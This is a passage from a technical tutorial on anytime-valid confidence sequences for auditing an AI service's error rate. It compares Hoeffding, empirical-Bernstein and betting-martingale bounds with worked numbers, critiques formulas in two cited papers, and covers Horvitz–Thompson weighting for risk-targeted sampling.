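The normal mixture is eventually wider than the stitched bound, because its margin shrinks like $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log\log t/t}$. But in the comparison by Howard and colleagues, the normal mixture was narrower over about three orders of magnitude in sample size, and they recommend stitching only when a simple closed form is essential. They also prove that tightening a mixture boundary at every sample size raises its worst-case failure probability above $\alpha$. That worst case covers all processes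 that satisfy Hoeffding's condition, so a better bound for error rates needs more information about the data.

### Why variance matters for rare errors

Hoeffding's bound does not use the actual variance. Its term $\lambda^2/8$ allows for a variance of 1/4, that of a fair coin flip and the largest possible for a variable between 0 and 1. An error indicator with $p = 1\%$ has variance $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, about 25 times smaller, so the standard deviation of $\hat p_t$ is about five times smaller than the bound allows for. No choice of $\lambda$, epochs or weights can recover this factor of five.

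A margin of 2 percentage points would be quite informative for a service with a 50% error rate, but much less so for one with a 1% error rate, because the margin would be twice the rate.

Replacing the 1/4 in the normal mixture with an estimate of the variance can make the intervals too narrow when errors are rare. Howard and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 observations each. When 1% of observations were ones, the intervals excluded the true mean too often. An auditor who happens to see few errors gets both a low $\hat p_t$ and a low variance estimate, so the interval is too narrow when its center is too low.

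### The empirical-Bernstein bound

The empirical-Bernstein theorem of Howard and colleagues uses the observed spread of the data and keeps the guarantee. Before each check, the auditor writes down a guess $g_i$ between 0 and 1 for its result. She may use anything she already knows, such as the average so far or a daily pattern, but not the result of check $i$. She then keeps a running total of her squared errors,

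$$V_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(E_i-g_i)^2.$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the running average of the error rate is below $\hat p_t + u(V_t)/t$ at every $t$, where the boundary function $u$ depends only on $\alpha$ and a few tuning constants. The width of the boundary now depends on $V_t$ instead of the number of checks, and $V_t$ grows slowly when the guesses are good.

The proof again builds a supermartingale. For $0 \leq \lambda < 1$, let $\psi(\lambda) = -\log(1-\lambda)-\lambda$, which is close to $\lambda^2/2$ when $\lambda$ is small. The main step is the inequality

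$$\exp\left(\lambda x-\psi(\lambda)x^2\right) \leq 1+\lambda x \quad \text{for all } x \geq -1.$$

Put $x = g_i - E_i$, which is never below $-1$, and take the expected value given everything before check $i$. The right side becomes $1+\lambda(g_i-p_i)$, which is at most $e^{\lambda(g_i-p_i)}$. Multiplying both sides by $e^{\lambda(p_i-g_i)}$ gives

$$E\left[\exp\left(\lambda(p_i-E_i)-\psi(\lambda)(E_i-g_i)^2\right)\right] \leq 1.$$

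So $\exp(\lambda D_t-\psi(\lambda)V_t)$ is a supermartingale. The guess cancels from the first term and affects only $V_t$, so a bad guess widens the bound but leaves it valid.

When errors are rare, the auditor can guess 0 every time. $V_t$ is then the number of errors found so far, and the proof becomes short. Each correct response multiplies the process by $e^{\lambda p}$, and each error multiplies it by $e^{\lambda p}(1-\lambda)$. The expected factor is $e^{\lambda p}(1-\lambda p)$, which is at most 1.

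Each $\lambda$ again gives a straight line, this time in $V_t$, and the auditor can stitch the lines together as before. Replacing $\psi(\lambda)$ by the slightly larger $\lambda^2/(2(1-\lambda))$ leads to a closed form. With the same growth factor and exponent, and constants rounded up, it is

$$u(v) = \sqrt{2.07\,v\,\ell(v)+1.46\,\ell(v)^2}+1.21\,\ell(v),$$

$$\ell(v) = 1.4\log\log_2(2v)+\log(3.11/\alpha),$$

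where the auditor uses $v = 1$ whenever $V_t$ is smaller than 1.

In the example she guesses 0 each time, so $V_t = 100$. Then $\ell(100)$ is about 7.0 and $u(100)$ is about 47. Dividing by 10,000 gives a margin of 0.47 points and an upper limit of 1.47%. Guessing the average so far would lower $V_t$ only to about 99. (Howard and colleagues also print a ready-made two-sided 95% formula with more generous rounding, which gives 0.58 points here.)

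A mixture improves on stitching here too. Howard and colleagues use one that amounts to giving $1-\lambda$ a gamma distribution cut off at 1. Its margin is about 0.30 points when tuned for $V_t = 100$. The auditor should tune it to the number of errors she expects, not the number of checks, because $V_t$ counts errors.

| Bound after 10,000 checks with 100 errors | Valid for | Margin above 1% (points) |
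|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | one look | 0.16 |
| Hoeffding | one look | 1.22 |
| Hoeffding, union bound | every look | 3.3 |
| Hoeffding, single line aimed at 10,000 checks | every look | 1.22 |
| Hoeffding, stitched | every look | 2.0 |
| Hoeffding, normal mixture aimed at 10,000 checks | every look | 1.39 |
| Empirical-Bernstein, stitched | every look | 0.47 |
| Empirical-Bernstein, mixture aimed at 100 errors | every look | 0.30 |

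Even the stitched empirical-Bernstein margin is well below Hoeffding's margin for a single look. The reduction in required checks is larger still, because the number required grows with the square of the precision. If the observed rate stays at 1%, the stitched Hoeffding limit takes about 41,000 checks to fall to 2%, while the stitched empirical-Bernstein limit takes about 3,000.

The bound also gives a sensible upper limit before any error has appeared, when the textbook interval shrinks to the single point 0. After 10,000 checks without an error, the stitched upper limit is 0.11%. It stays above zero because some terms in $u$ remain positive even when $v$ is small.

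The empirical-Bernstein margin is only slightly wider than the Hoeffding margin when the variance is large. With 5,000 errors in 10,000 checks and the average so far as the guess, the stitched empirical-Bernstein margin is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for stitched Hoeffding. Guessing 0 would be a mistake here because it would double $V_t$.

For zero-one data, the mean $p$ determines the variance, $p(1-p)$. Howard and colleagues describe another mixture that uses this fact, and its interval was slightly narrower than the empirical-Bernstein interval in their simulation with a 1% rate. They also simulated a variable with three possible values, one of them rare and extreme. The mean alone gave little information about the variance in that case, and only the empirical-Bernstein interval was both narrow and reliable. If an auditor records the share of errors per conversation,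 the variance can likewise be far below $p(1-p)$, and $V_t$ reflects this automatically.

All of these bounds have some slack because they control the tail through an exponential function. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, replace the exponential with a slower-growing function due to Bentkus. For a fixed sample size and a known limit on the variance, the resulting tail bound is at most $e^2/2 \approx 3.7$ times the best possible one. In their test with a true rate of 25% and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the Hoeffding bound failed 0.2% of the time and the Bentkus bound 1.4%. They stitch the Bentkus bound over epochs and add an upper limit for the unknown variance. In two applications, the method needed about half as many samples as its competitors. It assumes independent observations and has to be computed numerically.

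### A short formula that fails in the long run

Some recent papers use a simpler radius for a supposedly anytime-valid Hoeffding interval:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, states it for all $n$ and attributes it to earlier work by Howard and colleagues, but gives no derivation. At 10,000 checks with $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is 1.8 points, slightly less than the 2.0 of the stitched bound.

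The formula looks like a stitched bound with the exponent 1.4 lowered to 1. At $n = 2^k$ the expression inside the logarithm is $2(k+1)/\delta$, which corresponds to a budget of $\delta/(2(k+1))$ for epoch $k$. The sum of these budgets grows without limit, because $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$ does. It exceeds $\delta$ by the fourth epoch (8 to 15 checks), even for a one-sided bound.

This shows that the usual proof breaks down, but the formula could still be correct for another reason. The law of the iterated logarithm offers a test. If $p = 1/2$, the deviation of $\hat p_n$ from the truth comes arbitrarily close to $\sqrt{\log\log n/(2n)}$, in relative terms, infinitely often. The short radius equals

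$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2n)+\log(2.89/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which has the same leading term, so the law in its plain form cannot decide the matter.

A sharper version can. Kolmogorov stated it, and Erdős proved it for fair coins in 1942. Write the radius as $\varphi(n)$ standard errors, with $\varphi$ increasing. If the sum of

$$\frac{\varphi(n)}{n}\,e^{-\varphi(n)^2/2}$$

over all $n$ is infinite, then with probability 1 the deviation exceeds the radius infinitely often. For the short formula, $e^{-\varphi(n)^2/2}$ is $\delta/(2\log_2(2n))$. The terms are therefore larger than a constant times $1/(n\log n)$, and their sum is infinite. When the true rate is 50%, the interval is certain to exclude it sooner or later, for any $\delta$. The claim of coverage at every $n$ is false.

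However, the failure is extremely slow. For $p = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the total chance of a miss is still below 5% after a million checks, according to a rough calculation with the normal approximation. At an error rate of 1%, the slack that makes all Hoeffding bounds too wide for rare errors also protects the interval against misses.

Mohandas's experiments stop at 40 samples per prompt, where the radius is unlikely to cause trouble. However, the reported sample counts conflict with the printed formula. With an allowed violation rate of 40% and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula cannot approve a prompt before the 17th sample, even if no response violates the constraint, but the paper reports an average of 9.3 samples for its easy prompts, all of which were approved.

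*SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies datasets of computer code using the same logarithm in a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between probabilities that adapts to the true variance. This makes the interval much narrower for rare defects but removes the slack that protected coverage. For large samples the bound behaves like the short radius at $p = 1/2$, so the sharper test rules out permanent coverage at every defect rate strictly between 0 and 1.

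Their worked example also contains an error. For 7 defects in 2,500 items, they report an upper limit of 0.48% and declare the dataset clean at a tolerance of 0.5%. Their formula gives about 0.83%, so the correct decision was to keep checking. Even an exact two-sided 95% interval for a single look has an upper limit of about 0.58%.

Restoring a finite budget widens the margin only slightly. Howard and colleagues note that epoch shares can shrink almost as slowly as $1/k$, for example like $1/(k\log^s k)$ with $s > 1$, but this choice adds a triple logarithm to the bound. The stitched formula with exponent 1.4 is simpler, and its margin at 10,000 checks is only about 13% wider than the short radius.

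## Confidence sequences by betting

An auditor who bets using the Hoeffding process loses wealth on average even when the rate she bets against is the true one. If the process is tuned for 10,000 checks and the true error rate is 1%, her expected wealth falls from 1 to about 0.06 by the last check. Ville's inequality holds even if expected wealth stays at 1, so the loss only makes the bound wider. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) avoids this loss by letting the auditor bet on the results directly.

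### A fair game for every candidate rate

Suppose again that every response is equally likely to be checked. Let $X_i$ be the result of check $i$: 1 for an error and 0 for a correct response, or the share of errors if she checks whole conversations. For each candidate rate $m$, a bettor starts with one unit of money and chooses a stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing result $i$. After $t$ checks her wealth is

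$$K_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)\bigr).$$

The bettor gains from errors if her stake is positive and from correct responses if it is negative. With $m = 2\%$ and a stake of $-0.5$, a correct response multiplies her wealth by 1.01 and an error multiplies it by 0.51.

If the error rate really is $m$, the expected multiplier in each round is

$$E[1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)] = 1+\lambda_i(m-m) = 1,$$

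where the expectation is taken given everything before check $i$. The stake drops out, so $K_t(m)$ is a martingale under any betting system. The results don't have to be independent, but each must have expected value $m$ given the past, which rules out drift.

Ville's inequality also requires that wealth never goes below zero. The worst result for a positive stake is $X_i = 0$, which leaves a share $1-\lambda_i m$ of her money. For a negative stake it is $X_i = 1$, which leaves $1+\lambda_i(1-m)$. Both are nonnegative if

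$$-\frac{1}{1-m} \leq \lambda_i \leq \frac{1}{m}.$$

For $m = 2\%$ the stake can lie anywhere from $-1.02$ to 50. (The limits change when some responses are more likely to be checked than others.)

As before, the candidate values $m$ for which the wealth is still below the threshold, $C_t = \{m : K_t(m) < 1/\alpha\}$, form a confidence sequence by Ville's inequality. This holds for any stakes chosen before each result, so a poor choice can make the set wider than necessary but does not affect its coverage guarantee.

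### The stake that grows fastest

A bettor who knew the true rate $p$ could maximize her expected wealth, but this would be a mistake. If $p$ is below $m$, expected wealth is highest at the largest negative stake, $-1/(1-m)$, and the first error then takes everything. Because wealth is a product, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. For zero-one results this is

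$$g(\lambda) = p\log(1+\lambda(1-m)) + (1-p)\log(1-\lambda m).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{1+\lambda(1-m)} = \frac{(1-p)m}{1-\lambda m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda^* = \frac{p-m}{m(1-m)}.$$

At this stake, an error multiplies wealth by $p/m$ and a correct response multiplies it by $(1-p)/(1-m)$, so the best bet multiplies wealth by the likelihood ratio. With $p = 1\%$ and $m = 2\%$, the stake is $-0.51$, which reproduces the likelihood-ratio example at the start.

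Betting too much is worse than betting too little. In this example, half the best stake gives about 70% of the best stake's growth rate, while twice the best stake, the largest allowed, leads to ruin.

### Learning the stake from the data

The auditor doesn't know $p$, so she has to estimate the stake from earlier results. For zero-one data she can put the observed error rate $\hat p$ into the formula for $\lambda^*$, but she needs to smooth the estimate or cap the stake, because until the first error $\hat p$ is 0 and the formula gives the ruinous stake $-1/(1-m)$. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas cap the stake at $c/m$ on the positive side and $c/(1-m)$ on the negative side, with $c$ equal to 1/2 or 3/4. She can then lose at most a fraction $c$ of her wealth on any single result.

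Their default is a plug-in stake, whose size before capping is the same for every $m$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\alpha)}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}\,t\log(t+1)}}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ is a smoothed estimate of the variance from the first $t-1$ results. The formula comes from the width of the interval. With a small constant stake $\lambda$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the margin after $t$ checks is roughly

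$$\frac{\log(2/\alpha)+\sigma^2t\lambda^2/2}{t\lambda},$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log(2/\alpha)/(\sigma^2t)}$. The extra factor $\log(t+1)$ spreads the effort over all sample sizes instead of aiming at one. At an error rate of 1%, the stake is about 0.3 at the 1,000th check and 0.09 at the 10,000th.

Other rules aim at growth directly and choose a different stake for each $m$. The purest one takes the constant stake that would have made the most money on the results so far. For shares between 0 and 1, this requires solving an equation numerically for every candidate at every check. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give two shortcuts. The first replaces the equation by an approximation and leads to

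$$\lambda = \frac{\hat p-m}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat p-m)^2}.$$

The first shortcut works poorly for rare errors. With $\hat p = 1\%$ and $m = 2\%$, the stake is $-1.0$, almost twice the best one, and without a cap an error would leave the bettor 2% of her wealth. The second shortcut maximizes a lower bound on the wealth. For zero-one data and $m$ above $\hat p$, its formula simplifies to $(\hat p-m)/(m(1-\hat p))$, which is $-0.505$ here, very close to the best stake. This makes it the better choice for an auditor who wants an upper limit on a low error rate.

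The online Newton step, a method from machine learning, adjusts the previous stake instead of computing a new one. After each check the bettor computes the slope of her log-wealth,

$$z_t = \frac{X_t-m}{1+\lambda_t(X_t-m)},$$

and adds $z_t^2$ to a running total $A_t$ that starts at 1. The next stake is $\lambda_t+2.22\,z_t/A_t$, subject to the cap. (The printed algorithm has the signs for a game with multiplier $1-\lambda(X-m)$. Used unchanged in the game above, it would still be valid, but it would move the stake in the wrong direction.)

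Rare errors cause problems for this rule too. Suppose $m = 2\%$ and a run of correct responses has pushed the stake to its cap of $-0.51$. The first error then moves the stake to about $+0.4$, so the bettor starts betting on errors and needs about 40 correct responses to bring the stake back to zero. These swings shrink as $A_t$ grows.

### Mixtures and the closed form for zero-one data

The bettor can also divide her money equally among several rules and never move it between them. Her wealth is then the average of what each rule would have produced from the full starting amount, which is again a martingale. With 20 constant stakes spread over the allowed range, she always has at least one twentieth of the wealth that the best stake alone would have produced. To exclude $m$, the logarithm of the best stake's wealth therefore has to exceed the usual threshold by at most $\log 20 \approx 3$,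 however long the audit runs.

For zero-one data she can divide her money among all possible stakes at once. Each stake corresponds to an alternative rate $q$, and after $k$ errors in $t$ checks it has earned

$$\frac{q^k(1-q)^{t-k}}{m^k(1-m)^{t-k}}.$$

Averaging over all $q$ between 0 and 1 with equal weight gives

$$K_t(m) = \frac{B(k+1,\,t-k+1)}{m^k(1-m)^{t-k}}, \qquad B(k+1,\,t-k+1) = \frac{k!\,(t-k)!}{(t+1)!}.$$

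The auditor needs only the two counts $k$ and $t$. She finds the ends of the interval by solving $K_t(m) = 1/\alpha$ for $m$, which any spreadsheet with a goal-seek function can do. She should work with logarithms, because the factorials soon become too large.

The same formula has a Bayesian reading. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021) show that the ratio of prior to posterior density at the true value is always a martingale. With a uniform prior on the error rate, this ratio is the formula above. The coverage guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, but a bad prior widens the interval and one centered near the true error rate narrows it. The paper recommends the uniform prior for an auditor who doesn't know what error rate to expect.

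A bettor who updates her stake before each check can also implement the uniform mixture. Before check $i$ she forecasts an error with probability $q_i = (k+1)/(i+1)$, where $k$ is the number of errors so far, and bets $\lambda_i = (q_i-m)/(m(1-m))$. This forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, which provides the smoothing that the raw error rate lacked. The table follows her for the candidate $m = 10\%$ through four checks, the third of which finds an error.

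| Check | Forecast $q_i$ | Stake $\lambda_i$ | Result | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4.44 | correct | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2.59 | correct | 0.741 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1.67 | error | 2.500 | 1.029 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 3.33 | correct | 0.667 | 0.686 |

The closed form gives the same answer, since $B(2,4) = 0.05$ and $0.05/(0.1 \times 0.9^3) \approx 0.686$. The bettor starts by assigning an error a probability of one half, so she loses money on the first correct responses even if the true rate is far below 10%. Her forecasts improve with more checks, but her wealth still reflects the early losses.

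The 2021 paper was written for an auditor who draws from a closed batch, such as last month's log of $N$ responses, and never draws the same one twice. The target is then the realised error rate of the log. In round $i$ the bettor replaces $m$ by

$$m_i = \frac{Nm-(X_1+\dots+X_{i-1})}{N-i+1},$$

the share of errors that would remain among the undrawn responses if the rate in the whole log were $m$. Chance enters only through the random order of the draws. The auditor therefore needs no assumption about how the errors arose, and the interval shrinks to a point once she has checked everything.

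### Betting on both sides

A bettor who wants both a lower and an upper limit can split her money. In the hedged bet of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, a share $\theta$, usually one half, goes to a bettor $K^+$ who uses only positive stakes, and the rest goes to a bettor $K^-$ who uses only negative ones. The auditor excludes $m$ when

$$\max\{\theta K_t^+(m),\,(1-\theta)K_t^-(m)\} \geq 1/\alpha.$$

The sum of the two accounts is a martingale and the maximum never exceeds it, so the guarantee holds. Using the sum would give a slightly narrower set, but the difference was negligible in their simulations.

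With the maximum, the set is always an interval if the stakes before capping are the same for every $m$, as with the plug-in rule. In that case, $K_t^+(m)$ never rises as $m$ rises and $K_t^-(m)$ never falls, so the candidates that survive both tests have no gaps. Rules that choose a separate stake for each $m$ don't guarantee an interval, although Waudby-Smith and Ramdas say they had to search for cases with gaps. One remedy is to compute the stakes only for the two current ends of the interval and use them for all candidates.

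An auditor who needs only an upper limit should put all her money on $K^-$. She then excludes $m$ when $K_t^-(m)$ reaches 20 instead of 40.

The uniform mixture improves in the same way. For the candidate $m = 2\%$, it places only a fiftieth of the money on rates below $m$, and the rest makes it harder to establish an upper limit. If the bettor spreads all her money evenly over the rates from 0 to $m$, her wealth is

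$$K_t^-(m) = \frac{1}{m}\int_0^m \frac{q^k(1-q)^{t-k}}{m^k(1-m)^{t-k}}\,dq.$$

The integral is an incomplete beta function, which statistical software can compute. This wealth also never falls as $m$ rises, so the upper limit is the single point where it reaches $1/\alpha$.

### 200 checks without an error

The choice of stakes matters most early in an audit. The table gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate from several methods when the first 200 checks find either no errors or one. All of these methods are valid at every look.

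| Method | No error in 200 | One error in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical-Bernstein, stitched | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Uniform mixture | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Plug-in stakes, upper side only, $c = 1/2$ | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Mixture over rates below $m$ | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Largest stake, $-1/(1-m)$ | 1.5% | no new limit |

The bettor with the largest stake multiplies her money by $1/(1-m)$ at every correct response. After 200 correct responses and no errors, she excludes every error rate $m$ for which $(1-m)^{200} \leq 0.05$, which gives an upper limit of 1.5%. A single look at 200 checks without an error gives the same exact limit, so looking after every check does not loosen it in this case.

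An error reduces her wealth to zero for every candidate rate, and it stays at zero. If the true rate is constant, she may keep the limit she had already reached, but she can never improve it. An error on check 101 would therefore leave her limit at 3.0%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of getting through 200 checks without an error is only 13%.

The plug-in bettor always bets her cap, so one error halves her wealth and raises her limit by less than a percentage point. The mixture over rates below $m$ does even better and needs no tuning. An auditor who expects a rate near 1% could replace the uniform prior with one with mean 1%, such as a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99. This gives a limit of 2.0% when the checks find no error.

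After 10,000 checks with 100 errors, the stitched empirical-Bernstein bound and the uniform mixture both give an upper limit of about 1.5%, and the mixture over rates below $m$ gives 1.3%. The exponential method is almost as tight by this point because its game is nearly fair when errors are rare. With a guess of 0 and the $\lambda$ suited to 100 errors, its bettor loses about 3% of her money on average over the 10,000 checks, compared with 94% in Hoeffding's game.

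### Published comparisons and computing time

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas compared the methods on simulated zero-one and continuous data, each with high and low variance. For fair coin flips, the hedged interval was about as wide as the Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein intervals built with plug-in stakes. It was clearly narrower for skewed, low-variance data, such as draws from a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 30, whose mean is 0.25. The plots average only five runs each, so small differences in them mean little.

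*Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) repeated the test on that beta distribution with 10,000 observations. The betting interval was narrower than the plug-in empirical-Bernstein interval up to about 3,000 observations, and the two were comparable after that. The advantage of betting was also largest early on in the zero-one calculations above.

In another simulation, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas chose data whose early observations were a poor guide for setting later stakes. The first 250 observations had a variance of about 0.012, and all later ones were coin flips with a variance of 0.25 and the same mean. The betting intervals shrank more slowly after the change, but they stayed valid and were still much narrower than the alternatives. An auditor could see such a change if conversations that used to contain a few errors each became either entirely right or entirely wrong.

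The paper compares betting intervals with Hoeffding's in simulations and also proves a result about them. With suitable stakes, a betting interval computed once, at a fixed sample size, always lies inside the two-sided Hoeffding interval if the sample has at least $40\log(2/\alpha)$ observations, which is 148 for a 95% interval.

Betting requires more computation because the auditor has to track wealth separately for many candidate error rates. On a laptop, with 1,000 coin flips and 1,000 candidate rates, the fastest method computed stakes only for the ends of the interval and took 0.08 seconds. The hedged bet with plug-in stakes took 0.25 seconds, a hedged mixture of 20 stakes per side took 1.4 seconds, the online Newton step took 12 seconds, and the rule that solves for the best past stake took 197 seconds. These times hardly matter when each check requires a model run or a human judgement,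 except perhaps for an operator who monitors thousands of services at once. For zero-one data, the closed-form mixture doesn't need a grid of candidate rates.

### Why every good method is a betting method

A method is admissible if no other valid method gives intervals that are never wider and sometimes narrower. Ramdas and colleagues report a 2020 theorem that admissible anytime-valid methods must be based on nonnegative martingales. The argument is short for zero-one data with a constant error rate.

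Take any confidence sequence and any candidate $m$, and suppose the true rate is $m$. Let $a$ be the probability that the sequence ever excludes $m$, which is at most $\alpha$. (If $a = 0$, there is nothing to improve.) After each check, let a bettor's wealth be the probability, given the results so far, that the sequence ever excludes $m$, divided by $a$. This wealth starts at 1 and is never negative. It is a martingale because the current probability is the average of the possible next ones. Once the sequence has excluded $m$, the probability is 1 and the wealth is $1/a$, which is at least $1/\alpha$. The bettor therefore excludes $m$ no later than the original sequence does.

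Such a bettor always exists because the result $X$ of a check has only two possible values. Each step of the martingale therefore has two possible multipliers, which must average to 1 when the error rate is $m$. Any such pair has the form $1+\lambda(X-m)$ for some stake $\lambda$.

When results can take any value between 0 and 1, many distributions share the mean $m$, and a martingale must be fair under all of them. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that it must still have the form $K_t(m)$, because the multiplier minus 1 must average to zero under every distribution with mean $m$, and only a multiple of $X-m$ does that.

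The theorem does not specify which stakes to use. An auditor can replace any valid bound with a betting bound at least as good, but the replacement may be hard to compute, and no set of stakes is best for every error rate and sample size. The choice among the three families therefore depends on the data and on how much the auditor is willing to compute and explain.

| | Hoeffding | Empirical-Bernstein | Betting |
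|---|---|---|---|
| Data | any values from 0 to 1 | any values from 0 to 1 | any values from 0 to 1; the closed-form mixture needs zero-one data |
| Target | running average rate | running average rate | constant rate |
| Upper limit, 200 checks without an error | 13.6% (stitched) | 5.4% (stitched) | 2.2% to 4.1% (mixtures) |
| Upper limit, 10,000 checks with 100 errors | 3.0% (stitched) | 1.5% (stitched), 1.3% (tuned mixture) | 1.3% to 1.5% (mixtures) |
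| Computing cost | one formula | one formula and a running sum; the mixture needs a numerical search | a numerical search for zero-one data; otherwise wealth for a grid of candidates |
| Ease of use | needs only the average and the number of checks | needs a guess before each check, which can always be 0 for rare errors | needs a stake before each check, except with the closed form |

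## Horvitz–Thompson weights for adaptively chosen checks

The bounds so far assume that the auditor checks every response with the same probability. Most auditors would rather spend their checks where they expect errors. Suppose a cheap classifier marks 10% of the traffic as risky. Risky responses are wrong 8% of the time and ordinary ones 0.22% of the time, so the overall error rate is still 1%. The auditor verifies each risky response with probability 20% and each ordinary one with probability 1/30, or about 3.3%. After 100,000 requests she has made about 5,000 checks, the same number as under uniform 5% sampling, with results like these:

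| | Responses | Errors | Verification probability | Checks | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 800 | 1/5 | 2,000 | 160 |
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 198 | 1/30 | 3,000 | 7 |
| All | 100,000 | 998 | | 5,000 | 167 |

The share of errors among the checks is 3.3%, more than three times the true rate of 1%. More data would make this worse, because a confidence sequence built on the raw results would narrow around 3.3% and exclude the true rate.

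The auditor can correct the bias because she knows how likely each check was. She counts each checked risky response as 5 responses and each checked ordinary response as 30. This gives an estimate of $160 \times 5 + 7 \times 30 = 1{,}010$ errors in 100,000 responses, or 1.01%.

### Why the weighted values are unbiased

Horvitz and Thompson published this weighting for sample surveys in 1952. Let $A_t$ be 1 if the auditor verifies response $t$ and 0 if she does not. The Horvitz–Thompson value is

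$$Z_t = \frac{A_tE_t}{\pi_t}.$$

She can compute $Z_t$ for every response, because it is 0 whenever she skips the check, whether or not the response was an error. Her estimate of the error rate after $t$ responses is the average of these values.

To see that the estimate is right on average, fix everything that happened before response $t$, the response itself, and whether it is an error. The only thing still open is the auditor's coin toss, which comes up "verify" with probability $\pi_t$. Hence

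$$E[Z_t \mid \text{past, response } t, E_t] = \pi_t \cdot \frac{E_t}{\pi_t} + (1-\pi_t)\cdot 0 = E_t.$$

Since $Z_t - E_t$ has mean zero whatever came before, the running sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}(Z_i-E_i)$$

is a martingale. The auditor cannot compute this sum, because she never learns $E_i$ for the responses she skipped, but she can still bound how far it strays from zero.

The proof holds for any $\pi_t$ above zero that she fixes before the toss. She may base it on earlier verification results and anything visible about the response, such as its length, topic or risk score. If she finds an error in a medical answer, she can double the probability of checking answers to medical questions from the next request.

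The proof also requires no assumptions about how errors arise, so they may cluster or follow a daily pattern. It relies only on the randomness of the auditor's coin, so the values $Z_t$ can bound the realised error rate of the responses served. Averaging over $E_t$ as well gives $E[Z_t \mid \text{past}] = p_t$, so they can also bound the running average rate.

### Weights inside the three families

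From here on, $t$ counts all responses served, not only the checked ones. The bounds now cover the average over all traffic, whereas the unweighted bounds covered only the checked responses.

Hoeffding's bound depends on the range of the observations. Let $\pi_{\min}$ be the smallest verification probability the auditor ever uses. $Z_t$ lies between 0 and $1/\pi_{\min}$, so every Hoeffding margin grows by the factor $1/\pi_{\min}$. The single line aimed at $t$ responses gives

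$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2t}},$$

which is 11.6 percentage points in the example, far too wide to be of use. The bound has to allow for a variance of $(1/\pi_{\min})^2/4 = 225$ per response, when the actual variance of $Z_t$ is about 0.1. Even for uniform sampling the weighted form is a poor choice. It gives 7.7 points at $\pi_t = 5\%$, while Hoeffding's line applied to the 5,000 checks alone gives 1.7.

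The empirical-Bernstein bound needs observations between 0 and 1, so the auditor applies it to $\pi_{\min}Z_t$ and divides the margin by $\pi_{\min}$ at the end. If she guesses 0 every time, the running total of squares is

$$V_t = \sum_{\text{errors found}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\min}}{\pi_i}\right)^2.$$

An error among the ordinary responses adds 1 to this total, and an error among the risky ones adds $(1/6)^2 = 1/36$. The 167 errors add up to $V_t \approx 11.4$. The stitched boundary is $u(11.4) \approx 21.9$, so the margin is $30 \times 21.9/100{,}000$, or 0.66 points. This bound and Hoeffding's each use the same formula for the realised error rate as for the running average rate, because their proofs use only the conditional mean of $Z_t$, which can be taken as $E_t$ or $p_t$.

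For a constant error rate, the auditor can also bet on $Z_t$ directly, so that each response multiplies her wealth by $1+\lambda_i(Z_i-m)$. With the negative stakes that give an upper limit, the worst result is now $Z_i = 1/\pi_{\min}$, and her wealth stays nonnegative only if

$$\lambda_i \geq -\frac{\pi_{\min}}{1-\pi_{\min}m}.$$

The cap on negative stakes is very close to $-\pi_{\min}$, here $-0.033$, compared with about $-1$ for unweighted checks. Positive stakes can still go up to $1/m$.

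The bettor must choose her stake $\lambda_t$ before she sees any feature of the response, so the stake cannot follow $\pi_t$ when $\pi_t$ depends on the response. Following it would let her bet more on risky responses, where an error loses her less of her wealth, but it would also bring back the sampling bias. With $\lambda_t = -c\,\pi_t$, for example, the weight cancels and the product $\lambda_tZ_t$ equals $-c\,A_tE_t$. Her stake must therefore be safe for the smallest probability that might come up. If $\pi_t$ depends only on earlier results, she knows it in advance and can adjust the cap on her stake to it.

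The table compares the two sampling plans after 100,000 requests and about 5,000 checks. Uniform sampling found 50 errors. The betting rows use the best constant stake for these counts, so a bettor who has to learn her stake will do somewhat worse.

| Margin above the estimate (percentage points) | Uniform 5% | 20% and 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, one look | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Hoeffding on $Z_t$, single line | 7.7 | 11.6 |
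| Empirical-Bernstein, stitched | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Betting, constant stake | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Checking risky traffic more often halves the variance of $Z_t$, from 0.20 to 0.10, which cuts the standard error by about 30%. The betting confidence sequence keeps most of that gain, but the stitched bound keeps less because some of its terms grow with $1/\pi_{\min}$ and don't depend on the variance.

### The price when the checks find no error

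The comparison reverses if no check finds an error. A bettor at the largest stake then multiplies her wealth by $1/(1-\pi_{\min}m)$ at every response, checked or not. She excludes $m$ once $(1-\pi_{\min}m)^t \leq \alpha$, which gives the upper limit

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{1/t}}{\pi_{\min}} \approx \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\pi_{\min}t} \approx \frac{3}{\pi_{\min}t}$$

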